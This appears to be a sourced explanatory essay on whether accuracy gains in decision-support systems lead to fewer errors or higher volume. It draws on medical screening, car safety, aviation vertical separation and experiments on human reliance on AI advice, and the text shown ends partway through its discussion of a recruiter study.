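# Are AI accuracy gains spent on safety margins or on greater volume?

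## What a more accurate system can be used for

A decision-support system is software that ranks, flags or recommends cases while a person or an organisation formally decides what to do about them. The operator is whoever acts on the output. Armies use such systems to pick out people and buildings to attack, social media companies to find posts that break their rules, hospitals to spot cancers on X-rays, and welfare agencies and banks to look for fraud.

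The operator of a more accurate system can use the improvement in several ways, which affect people very differently. A hospital with a better cancer detector can send fewer healthy women for further tests or catch cancers it used to miss. It can also screen more women, call women back on fainter signs, have one doctor instead of two read each image, or run the same programme with fewer staff. A higher accuracy figure is compatible with all of these uses, including those that wrongly alarm more people than before.

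### Scores and thresholds

Most of these systems reduce the information about a case to a single score, which is higher for cases that look more like what the operator wants to find. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with the eye disease glaucoma, using the pressure inside the eye as the score. In its example, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A doctor who treats every reading of 30 or more as glaucoma will wrongly flag some healthy eyes (false positives) and fail to flag some diseased ones (misses). Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other, but it cannot remove both because the two groups overlap between 10 and 40.

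An accuracy gain shrinks the overlap between the scores of true cases and those of other cases. The usual measure is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of true cases caught against the share of other cases wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the operator along the curve, and a better system has a higher curve. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfection, and equals the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen other case.

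Operators tend to publish only one point on a system's ROC curve, so a change of threshold is easily mistaken for a better system. In a mammography example from Swets and colleagues, doctors using a strict threshold detect 80 of every 100 cancers and flag 20 of every 100 women without cancer. With a more lenient threshold, they detect 95 and flag 50. Someone who saw only the rise from 80 to 95 might credit a better test, when the doctors had only become more willing to call a mammogram positive. Swets and colleagues point out that even with all four figures, a reader cannot tell whether accuracy has changed without knowing the shape of the curve.

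Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. The error share is the share of actions that turn out to be wrong, which equals one minus precision if the operator acts on every flag. Both depend on the software and on the base rate, the share of true cases in the whole population screened.

### Volume times error share

The basic sum is short:

wrong actions = volume × error share

Volume here means the number of actions in a given period. An operator who takes 1,000 actions with an error share of 20% gets 200 of them wrong. If a better system halves the error share to 10%, the operator gets 100 wrong at the old volume, 200 at 2,000 actions and 500 at 5,000. The number of wrong actions falls only if volume grows by a smaller factor than the error share shrinks. Volume must therefore less than double if the error share halves, and grow less than tenfold if the error share falls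 from 20% to 2%.

Naito (2026) uses the example of a licensing agency to make the same point in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that must review AI-assisted submissions. If applications triple while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Naito concludes that where mistakes do severe harm, the limit should be based on the absolute number of failures, whatever the error rate.

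That is too hasty as a general rule, because greater volume also brings more correct actions. The 5,000 actions at a 10% error rate include 4,500 correct ones, compared with 800 at the start. If each of those is a cancer caught early, most people would accept 300 more false alarms. If each is an air strike, the trade looks very different, and people will also disagree about how much good a "correct" action does. The comparison also depends on what would otherwise have happened to the 4,000 extra cases. If clerks used to decide them, also with a 20% error rate, the full 5,000 cases used to produce 1,000 wrong decisions and now produce 500.

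The error share in the sum counts only the errors that remain after people have checked the output, and checking takes time. Naito writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, meaning that the number of cases times the reviewer time each one needs cannot exceed the reviewer time available. An operator who doubles the volume without adding staff halves the time per case. In a hypothetical example, if a system errs in 20% of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch half of the errors, 100 wrong actions get through. If the error rate then falls to 10% while volume doubles, and the hurried reviewers catch only a quarter of the errors, the system still makes 200 errors, but 150 get through.

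The operator would see the opposite trend in its own records. Reviewers caught 100 errors before and catch 50 now, so the number of logged errors has halved even though wrong actions have risen by half. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with volume. Naito cites research on patent examiners as evidence that review time matters. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. Better software may also make the remaining errors harder to catch, since human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of errors when errors are rare.

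Naito's model concerns places such as patent offices, courts and journals, where outsiders decide how much work comes in. The same arithmetic applies to an army or a bank, but they largely decide for themselves whether to increase their volume.

### One improvement, several ways to spend it

In practice, the operator partly chooses the error share by setting the threshold, although the share is a fixed input in the sum. A worked example shows how much the operator can vary it.

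In this example, 1,000 of 100,000 people are true cases, and the scores of true cases and of everyone else follow two bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width. The measure of accuracy is the separation, the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Under these assumptions, the mammography figures above, 80 and 20 against 95 and 50, correspond to separations of 1.68 and 1.64, so they describe practically the same test.

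The old system has a separation of 2, which corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. Its operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of the 99,000 other people, which produces 990 false positives. This threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the ordinary group's average score and therefore 0.33 above the true cases' average, so the system catches only 37% of true cases (372 people) and misses 628. Of its 1,362 flags, 27% are right.

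The new system has a separation of 3 and an area of 0.98. The operator can now choose among settings such as these:

| Setting | True cases caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Chance that a person exactly at the threshold is a true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 372 | 628 | 990 | 27% | 13% |
| New system, same number caught | 372 | 628 | 44 | 89% | 71% |
| New system, same number wrongly flagged | 750 | 250 | 990 | 43% | 11% |
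| New system, same precision | 841 | 159 | 2,240 | 27% | 4% |

An operator who cares only about false positives can cut them by more than 95% without giving anything up. One who cares about misses can double the number of correct detections without wrongly flagging more people. In the bottom row, precision is unchanged, so the operator could truthfully tell a court or a parliament that the system is as reliable as ever, yet the number of people wrongly flagged has risen from 990 to about 2,240. Only the volume figure shows that increase.

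The last column is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the threshold, multiplied by the base odds of 1 to 99. It measures the bar for action better than the raw score does, since a score of 70 may mean different things on the old and new software. Swets and colleagues describe a formula for the best threshold that depends on the base rate and on the harms and benefits of right and wrong decisions. If none of those has changed, the operator has no reason to start acting on weaker evidence. Holding the bar at 13% with the new system would catch about 731 true cases and wrongly flag about 850 people, reducing both missed cases and false flags. The total number of flags would still rise from 1,362 to roughly 1,580, so a moderate rise in volume does not by itself prove that an operator has lowered the bar. Real scores seldom follow neat bell curves, and the exact figures would change with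 the shape of the curves.

### The average case and the next case

A lower threshold adds cases that score below every case already flagged, so the added flags are less likely to be right than the average flag. In the table, moving the new system from 990 to 2,240 wrong flags adds about 1,340 flags in total but finds only about 91 more true cases, so fewer than 7% of the added flags are right. The operator would still report that 27% of all flags are right, because the higher-scoring cases raise the average.

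Dutch breast screening shows this gap in practice. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026), van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues had 21 radiologists give a suspicion score to every mammogram they read in their ordinary work, then followed the women for two years. The study did not involve AI. Across the 40,829 readings in the final data, the radiologists recommended further tests in 921, and 236 of those (26%) involved cancer. Van der Waal and colleagues used the scores to estimate the effect of changing the threshold for recommending tests. Ten more recommendations per 1,000 readings would have found 0.29 more cancers, so about 3% of the added recommendations would have been right. A health minister who expected the 26% rate to hold for the added recommendations would overestimate the extra cancers found by a factor of about nine. Ten fewer recommendations per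 1,000 readings would have found 0.65 fewer cancers.

The added cases can also matter less. In England, the upper limit for useful recall is 7% of women at their first screening and 4% at later ones, according to modelling reported in *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade*. Above those rates, doctors find very few extra cancers, mainly low- and intermediate-grade growths still confined to the milk ducts.

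The same pattern appears in spending. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital to see which patients had benefited from tests for a blocked heart artery. Overall, the tests seemed worthwhile, at $89,714 per year of life saved. But when a machine-learning model sorted the patients by risk, 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. Similarly, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016) found in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* that doctors who order more scans for blood clots in the lung find fewer clots per scan.

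Precision is therefore a poor guide to where the threshold lies. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives the example of a hypothetical police force that searches blue drivers who have at least a 25% chance of carrying contraband and red drivers who have at least a 30% chance. Searches of blue drivers still find contraband more often, because enough blue drivers are far above the threshold to raise their average. The hit rates alone would suggest, wrongly, that the police require stronger evidence to search blue drivers. An army or a bank whose hit rate rises may likewise have lowered its threshold.

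The case for expansion is stronger when the operator has been ranking cases poorly, because the added cases are worse than average only if the operator was already taking cases in the right order. The doctors whom Mullainathan and Obermeyer observed were not. They tested many low-risk patients and left many high-risk ones untested, some of whom later had heart attacks or died. A better system can correct a poor ranking and reach good cases that the operator had left out. If the ranking was already sound, lowering the threshold brings in cases of the 3% kind.

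### Why operators might expand

An operator could use a more accurate system to do the same amount of work with fewer mistakes. Three ideas from other fields give reasons to doubt that this will happen. People often confuse these ideas, although their predictions differ.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection or a tool has made each act safer. A standard example is a driver who follows the next car more closely after getting anti-lock brakes. The effect depends on the driver noticing the improvement, and it usually cancels only part of the benefit. The equivalent in decision support is a reviewer who trusts the system and checks less carefully, or who accepts weaker evidence because the software has been right so often. Fear of the consequences restrains a reviewer much less than a driver, because a driver who brakes late can be hurt, while a reviewer hardly ever suffers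 for approving a wrong flag.

The rebound effect, a concept from energy economics, is a rise in use that results from greater efficiency and cancels part or all of the expected saving. Economists express it as the fraction of that saving that is lost. In the example above, halving the error share should have saved 100 wrong actions. If volume grows from 1,000 to 1,500 actions, the operator makes 150 wrong ones and the rebound is 50%. At 2,000 actions it is 100%. At 5,000 it is 400%, and the operator would have done less harm with the old system. This can happen without anyone becoming careless, because the operator takes more actions when each one is cheaper or more worthwhile. How many more depends on how much unmet demand there was.

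The law of stretched systems makes a broader claim about work in general. As Woods states it in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002), every system runs at its capacity, and any improvement will be "exploited to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity". Woods credits the law partly to Hirschhorn. Woods's main example comes from a history of the 1991 Gulf War by Cordesman and Wagner, who found that commanders treated almost every device meant to relieve their personnel as a reason to demand more of them, at a faster pace and in more complicated conditions.

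Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, use hospitals to show how a gain in safety can be used up. They picture an organisation as a point that moves within the boundaries of bankruptcy, overwork and accident. Pressure to save money and effort pushes the point away from the first two and towards the third. To stay safe, people keep to an informal line some way short of the accident boundary. The gap between that line and the boundary is a safety margin, the difference between the errors a system produces in use and the most its operator or regulator will tolerate. Only accidents reveal exactly where the accident boundary is. After a long period without one, people cross the informal line without consequence, and the line moves closer to the boundary. New information technology may move the accident boundary further away, but Cook and Rasmussen warn that the informal line may also move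 and use up the added margin.

The three explanations differ on what stops the expansion. Under risk compensation, it stops when the danger feels as large as it did before. Operators would take less care per case even at a constant volume, and would change nothing if they did not know the system had improved. Under the rebound effect, it stops when demand runs out. Operators would handle more cases with the same care for each, but volume would hardly grow where something outside their control fixes it, such as the list of women due for screening. Under the law of stretched systems, it stops when staff and equipment reach their limit, with no slack left. If human checking is the bottleneck, operators cut back on checking.

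The law is the boldest of the three claims and the hardest to test. It doesn't specify how quickly or by when a system will be stretched, so a defender can always reply that an organisation with slack has not been stretched yet. The evidence for it is also skewed towards failures. Woods writes that researchers notice such laws through the bad consequences of breaking them, and people who study breakdowns will see many stretched systems. Studies of road and air traffic provide firmer tests of all three ideas, and experiments can show whether individuals try less hard once they get better advice.

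### What evidence would settle a case

To find out how an operator used an accuracy gain, one needs the volume, error share, threshold and amount of checking per case from before and after the change. Each of these can be misleading in a different way.

Volume has to be counted the same way before and after the system improves, since an operator can process far more cases than it acts on. Measuring the share of errors requires someone to establish the truth independently. For misses, that means following up people the system never flagged, which few operators do. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could show that doctors had overlooked high-risk patients only because they traced what happened to the untested ones over the next thirty days. The threshold has to be comparable across two versions of the software, but raw scores usually are not, so the most informative figure is how often the system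 is right about cases just above the threshold. Checking can be measured by the minutes spent on each case, the number of people who look at it, or how often they overrule the system, though a low rate of overruling may mean either that the system is good or that nobody is reading the cases.

Precision can also change for other reasons, and a change in the base rate is the easiest to overlook. If the number of true cases doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, as might happen in a wave of fraud, the old system from the worked example would catch 744 people and wrongly flag 980 at the same threshold. Its precision would rise from 27% to 43%. The new system reached the same 43% at the old base rate because it was better, so precision alone can't show whether the system improved or the base rate rose.

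An operator can create a comparison group by introducing the system at different times in different units, as Naito suggests for testing controls on submissions, and comparing the units that have it with those still waiting. Sometimes chance creates the comparison group. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that staff on some emergency shifts test more readily than on others, and that patients do not choose their shift. Across all patients, more testing made no detectable difference to health. Among patients the model rated high-risk, the death rate over the following year was 2.5 percentage points lower for those who arrived on the shifts with the most testing.

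A change in lung scanning shows how far ordinary records can get. A pulmonary embolism is a clot stuck in an artery of the lung. In 1998 hospitals began to get a CT scan that shows such clots much more sharply than the older ventilation-perfusion scan. Wiener, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *When a test is too good*, assembled what followed in the United States:

- Among members of some American health plans, use of the CT scan rose from 0.3 to 4.0 per 1,000 people between 2001 and 2008, while the older scan fell from 2.3 to 1.1. Together the two roughly doubled.
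- Diagnoses rose by 80% between 1998 and 2006, from 62.1 to 112.3 per 100,000 adults.
- Deaths from pulmonary embolism in the population barely moved, from 12.3 to 11.9 per 100,000.
- Complications that were probably due to blood-thinning drugs, the standard treatment, rose from 3.1 to 5.3 per 100,000.

Wiener and colleagues argue that easy access to CT scans led doctors to lower their threshold for ordering one, and that many of the extra clots found needed no treatment. The volume figures are good, but nobody measured the threshold directly. The share of clots treated unnecessarily can't be calculated either, because doctors treated most of the patients and so never learned which clots would have dissolved on their own. A trial randomly assigned 1,417 patients to a CT scan or the older scan. CT found clots in 19.2% of its patients, against 14.2% for the older scan, so part of the national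 rise came from sharper pictures of the same sort of patient rather than any change in whom doctors chose to scan. Deaths were 0.3% in both groups, or about two people in each, which is too few to rule out a modest difference.

Western Australia shows expansion more cleanly because the CT scan was already in use there when the records begin. Youens, Doust and colleagues (2023), in *Computed Tomography Angiography for Detection of Pulmonary Embolism in Western Australia*, found that use of the scan rose from 3.3 to 17.1 per 10,000 people a year between 2003 and 2015. Among emergency patients, the share of scans that found a clot rose from 12.7% to 17.4% in 2005, then fell to 12.2%. If that share held for all scans, the number that found nothing grew about fivefold while the yield ended almost where it began, much as in the bottom row of the table. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected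 of Pulmonary Embolism* reports that elsewhere the yield fell from about 25% in the 2000s to around 5% in the most recent trials, with ten times as many patients investigated.

To look for another explanation, Youens and his Australian colleagues also counted other CT scans of blood vessels, which doctors order for different reasons. These rose about 3.5-fold, from 6.3 to 22.0 per 10,000. The researchers take this as a sign that part of the growth came from having more scanners available.

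## Better brakes and better altimeters: two cases from before AI

When hospitals got a sharper lung scan, nobody directly measured how far doctors lowered their threshold for ordering it. Researchers have studied this kind of question for longer in road safety and aviation. Drivers of safer cars could keep the added safety or trade it for speed and ease. Economists and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about which they did. More accurate altimeters gave aviation authorities a similar choice between fewer collisions and more aircraft in the same airspace, and the authorities put their choice in writing.

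### Safer cars and the demand for risk

According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government in the mid to late 1960s required carmakers to fit seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined whether these rules had saved lives as expected. The result he was surest of, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

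Peltzman argued that drivers have a demand for risk because fast or inattentive driving saves time and effort. A safer car makes such driving less dangerous for them, so they do more of it. In his analysis, safety rules protected people inside cars, but deaths among people outside them rose enough to cancel the benefit. If that is right, riskier driving used up the entire expected safety gain and shifted harm to people the rules did not protect.

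He inferred this by relating national trends in deaths to economic and other variables. Such trends have many causes, and other researchers reached quite different answers. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to studies in which belts and the new designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking but much larger engineering benefits. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, reached a result closer to Peltzman's. Their estimate of offsetting was large but imprecise, and they expected new restraint rules combined with looser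 speed limits to reduce deaths only modestly.

National death figures are probably too coarse to settle this. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) make the same criticism of most of the literature, so they used data on individual drivers. They found that safety-conscious people were more likely to get airbags and anti-lock brakes, and that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They interpret this as drivers trading the added safety for faster trips.

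### Wilde's thermostat and the Munich taxis

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. He argued that each person has a target level of risk. Drivers compare the danger they perceive with the danger they are willing to accept, then speed up or slow down until the two match. On this account, better brakes cannot reduce accidents for long because they don't change the target. A lasting reduction requires measures that lower the risk people are willing to accept, such as rewards for accident-free driving.

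Peltzman's argument allows for any amount of offsetting, since drivers may respond to a safer car by taking a little more risk or a lot more. He found full cancellation empirically, but Wilde's theory predicts it, which makes the theory much easier to contradict in principle. In practice, nobody has an independent measure of drivers' target level of risk, so a defender can attribute any lasting fall in accidents to a fall in the target. The theory also requires drivers to notice changes that few could perceive, such as a one-quarter drop in their chance of dying in a crash.

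Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports an unusually good test of the theory. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning under hard braking, so the car stays stable and the driver can still steer. In the early 1980s the brakes had done well in trials, but few cars had them. The researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without them, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated. Some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

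*Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) reports that the two groups crashed about equally often, although some German accounts have the anti-lock taxis crashing slightly more. Evans adds that the groups had different kinds of crash, and that those the brakes apparently caused were milder than those they apparently prevented, so total harm probably fell. People who cite the study in support of Wilde tend to leave this out, but his theory predicts that total harm, as well as the number of crashes, stays level.

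Crash counts can also be equal even if drivers take no extra risks. Evans, who worked at General Motors, compared seven of its 1992 models, which had anti-lock brakes, with the 1991 versions, which did not. On wet roads in five US states, the newer cars were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner leaves less room for the driver following it, however carefully its own driver behaves. The newer cars also had a 39% higher risk of rolling over relative to other crashes. Faster driving may be the cause, but crash records cannot show it. In Canadian insurance data that Evans cites, cars with anti-lock brakes had 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% higher, so the total cost was almost unchanged.

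### When drivers compensate most

Seat belts fit Wilde's theory less well than brakes do. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory, researchers compared its drivers with those of neighbouring Nova Scotia before and after the law. They found no sign that the newly belted drivers went faster, followed more closely or turned through smaller gaps in traffic. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* describes a Dutch experiment that found the opposite. Habitual non-users who buckled up at the experimenter's request drove faster, kept closer to the car in front and braked later than they did unbelted. These were not typical drivers, and for them the belt was a conspicuous change. Even so, the article concludes that such behaviour does not cancel the belt's protection.

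Hedlund (2000) reviewed the evidence for and against risk compensation and proposed four conditions that make it likely. People must know the protection is there, it must affect them, they must have a reason to behave differently, and they must be free to do so. A padded dashboard barely meets the first condition, because most drivers never think about it. Anti-lock brakes in a taxi meet all four, because the driver feels them working, earns more by driving faster, and works unsupervised.

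Racing drivers have an even stronger motive. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers responded more to changes that made a crash survivable than to safety changes in general. Freedom to adjust also matters. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes et al. ran a simulation in which drivers could fully offset a change in danger by changing their behaviour, and on some measures they overcompensated. The researchers suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because some gave people no effective way to compensate.

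Ordinary drivers, then, usually lose part of the benefit. People tend to lose all of it when they profit from going faster and control their own speed. This is less reassuring for organisations than for commuters, since an organisation that acts on more cases often has both a motive and the freedom to do so.

### Halving the gap between aircraft

A standard altimeter calculates height from air pressure and becomes less accurate higher up. From 1958, the rules therefore kept aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically up to 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet apart at higher altitudes. By the 1990s, altimeters, onboard air data computers and autopilots had improved enough for regulators to consider 1,000-foot spacing up to 41,000 feet, known as reduced vertical separation. It began in March 1997 at only a few flight levels over the North Atlantic. Europe and much of Asia followed, and the Americas completed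 the change in January 2005.

Regulators used the better altimeters to add flight levels, when they could have left the gap alone and had a lower chance of collision. There are now 13 levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, up from seven. In its plans for Africa, the International Civil Aviation Organization, or ICAO (2008), the United Nations agency for air travel, presented the six extra levels as the most cost-effective way to cope with growing traffic. Airlines also got easier access to the heights at which they burn less fuel.

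Before the authorities reduced the vertical gap between aircraft, they set a limit on the resulting danger, called the target level of safety. For collisions due to lost vertical separation, the limit is five fatal accidents per billion flight hours (5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour). Technical errors by altimeters and other height-keeping equipment must cause fewer than 2.5 per billion hours. The total also includes operational errors, such as a pilot climbing without permission or a controller forgetting to tell a colleague that an aircraft is coming.

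The target is partly a convention. ICAO allows five fatal accidents per billion flight hours in each dimension separately, so sideways collisions have their own allowance. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* points out many gaps and inconsistencies among the targets for different kinds of accident.

Nobody can check such a limit by counting crashes, because there are too few. Regulators calculate the risk instead. Leaving out corrections for the size and speed of the aircraft, the technical part of the calculation is a product of three terms:

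risk per flight hour ≈ passings per hour × chance that the tracks overlap × chance that height errors close the gap

Suppose an aircraft passes two others an hour on the next level, and their tracks overlap in 5% of those passings. To stay within 2.5 accidents per billion hours, height errors may close the 1,000-foot gap in no more than one in 40 million passings. If traffic growth doubles the number of passings, the permitted frequency halves. Under this formula, denser traffic is acceptable only if the equipment is accurate enough to meet the stricter limit.

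Satellite navigation has made height errors more dangerous, because it keeps aircraft so close to the centre of their routes that two of them are more likely to collide if one strays in height. To reduce this risk, pilots over the North Atlantic now choose at random whether to fly along the centre line or one or two nautical miles to its right. SATMA, which monitors the South Atlantic, provisionally estimates that such offsets cut the 2025 vertical collision risk on the route between Europe and South America from 0.31 to 0.14 per billion hours.

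For the last term, regulators need to know how well aircraft hold their height. Each aircraft must carry two independent altitude systems with a combined error of no more than 200 feet, an alarm for straying from the chosen level, and an autopilot that can hold that level. *Reduced Vertical Separation Minima (RVSM)* explains that national authorities approve the aircraft and the crew training, and regional monitoring agencies check that those using the airspace have approval.

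In *Pre-Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean Region* (2005), the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR tested the African plan against both limits before it took effect. The change was then due in September 2006, but Africa did not make it until September 2008.

### What the monitoring found

Early experience was good. Aircraft without approval had to fly lower, but Flight Safety Digest's *Global Implementation of RVSM Nears Completion* (2004) reported no significant problems with crowding at lower altitudes or with turbulence from aircraft overhead. Recent figures are much less reassuring. The table gives estimates from PARMO (2025), the monitoring body for the Pacific, from AAMA's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2026), and from two ICAO reports, the *North Atlantic Annual Safety Report* and the *2025 Asia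 Pacific Consolidated Safety Report*.

| Airspace | Year | Technical risk (limit 2.5) | Total vertical risk (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 2023 | not given | 18.6 |
| Pacific | 2024 | 0.08 | 25.4 |
| Pacific, wider area | 2025 | 0.22 | 5.67 |
| North-east Asia | 2024 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Australia and neighbours | 2025 | 0.10 | 2.24 |
| North Atlantic | 2023 | not given | 20.3 |
| North Atlantic | 2024 | not given | 33.1 |

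*Estimated fatal accidents per billion flight hours.*

The altimeters have worked as well as regulators hoped. Technical risk in the Pacific in 2024 was about a thirtieth of its limit, and none of the 90 reported height deviations came from failed altitude equipment. People caused nearly all of the excess risk. In 53 of the 90 cases, controllers handing an aircraft to another control centre passed on wrong or late information, or none. Malaysia's regulator, CAAM, warned airlines about the same weakness in *Elevated Risk of Mid-Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025).

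The number of mistakes is a poor guide to danger. North-east Asia had 123 handover errors in 2024, more than the Pacific's total for all causes. These errors added nothing to North-east Asia's estimated risk because controllers could see the aircraft on surveillance and had a direct line to one another. Over the open Pacific, a mistake can last for hours. Five incidents accounted for 520 of the 880 minutes that aircraft spent at the wrong level.

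Better altimeters could not prevent these mistakes, but the old gap had given some protection against them. An aircraft that wrongly climbed 1,000 feet used to end up between two levels, still 1,000 feet from the next one, whereas now it reaches the next level. Regulators correctly judged that they no longer needed the second thousand feet to cover altimeter errors, but it had also protected against mistakes by people, who had not improved in the same way.

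At the 2024 rate of 33.1 per billion flight hours, the North Atlantic's 2.25 million flight hours would produce a fatal accident about every 13 years, compared with every 89 years at the target rate. There were none that year, but that is weak evidence of safety, since even at the 2024 rate about 93 years in 100 would pass without one. ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026) describes the region as "operationally sound today" but lists the excess over the target as an active issue. For 2025, ICAO reports record traffic, again no accidents, and a lower vertical risk than in 2024.

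### Who kept count

Each driver decided alone how much of the benefit of better brakes to keep, and the people most exposed to that choice, such as pedestrians, had no say in it. The Munich study measured the result carefully by comparing drivers who covered the same mileage under similar conditions, but it included only taxi drivers in one city.

The aviation record is far better because flight hours, spacing and estimated risk are all public, so an outsider can see when the risk exceeds the limit. But none of the monitoring figures covers the same airspace at the old spacing, so they cannot show how much of today's risk the denser traffic added. They also leave out how much time a controller has for each aircraft, which is where one would look for signs of reduced checking.

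Exceeding the limit also tends to prompt corrective measures rather than wider spacing. Risk in the North Atlantic was at least four times the target in both 2023 and 2024, but aircraft stayed 1,000 feet apart. After the Pacific incidents of 2024, the authorities changed software settings and gave controllers refresher training. In two of the five longest incidents, controllers had not acted on software warnings, which were repeated in one case.

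## Experiments on people given better AI advice

Researchers can test AI advice much as the Munich researchers tested anti-lock brakes. They give some people better AI advice and others worse advice or none, then compare how carefully each group works.

Better advice could lead reviewers to defer to the system, adopting its answer more often. They may also spend less time on each case, and they or their employer may take on more cases. Any of these changes can happen without the others. A reviewer can study a file for ten minutes and then defer, or reject a recommendation at a glance. Reports that Israeli officers approved targets in about 20 seconds describe time per case, but not how often the officers would have decided differently after a longer look. Most experiments give every participant the same number of cases, so they can measure deference and time but not volume.

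### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy or the importance of the task warrants. It leads to errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the system does better. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the airliner as civilian.

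People should agree with a system more often if its accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, so doing so is not in itself a bias. The worry is that they will trust it more than the improvement justifies. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The better system was also more consistent, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of consistency.

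An average rate of deference can also obscure who is harmed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc) reports three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. Participants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but they selectively followed its advice when that advice matched ethnic stereotypes.

### Recruiters with a better adviser

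The best-known experiment on this question is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). It starts with a simple model of a reviewer who gains one point for a right decision. Checking a case guarantees the right decision but brings a deduction of less than half a point, so it is worthwhile only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds that deduction.

Suppose checking a case takes effort worth 0.1 points and a wrong decision loses 1 point. If the system has an 88% chance of being right on each case, the reviewer checks them all and makes no mistakes. If a better system has a 92% chance, the reviewer checks none, and 8% of the decisions are wrong. This is a reasonable choice for the reviewer, who saves 0.1 points of effort per case for an expected loss of 0.08, but it is a problem for anyone who minds the errors more, such as a person wrongly flagged. In the model, a check always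 gives the right answer, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification.

To test the idea, he hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 résumés each and decide which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The résumés described real people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one right about 85% of the time, a practically perfect one, or no AI. He told them how accurate their AI was and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions. The first 12 résumés were for practice. The table covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

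| AI advice | Résumés on which recruiters followed it | Right decisions | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

*Estimates adjusted for differences between the recruiters.*

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters given the better of two imperfect AI systems did worse because they had stopped paying attention. The evidence for this is weak. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point score that also rewarded recruiters for being confident when right, the group with the weaker AI led by about 0.2 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance.

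The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger, but it hardly fits the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% system spent ten seconds longer. So the experiment shows that the less accurate system made people work harder, but it leaves open whether the more accurate one made them work less than they would have alone.

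The recruiters would have made more correct decisions if they had deferred to the AI more often. They disagreed with the 85% system on about 26% of résumés, and their final accuracy implies that they were wrong in roughly seven out of ten of those disagreements. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the system would have scored 85% without them.

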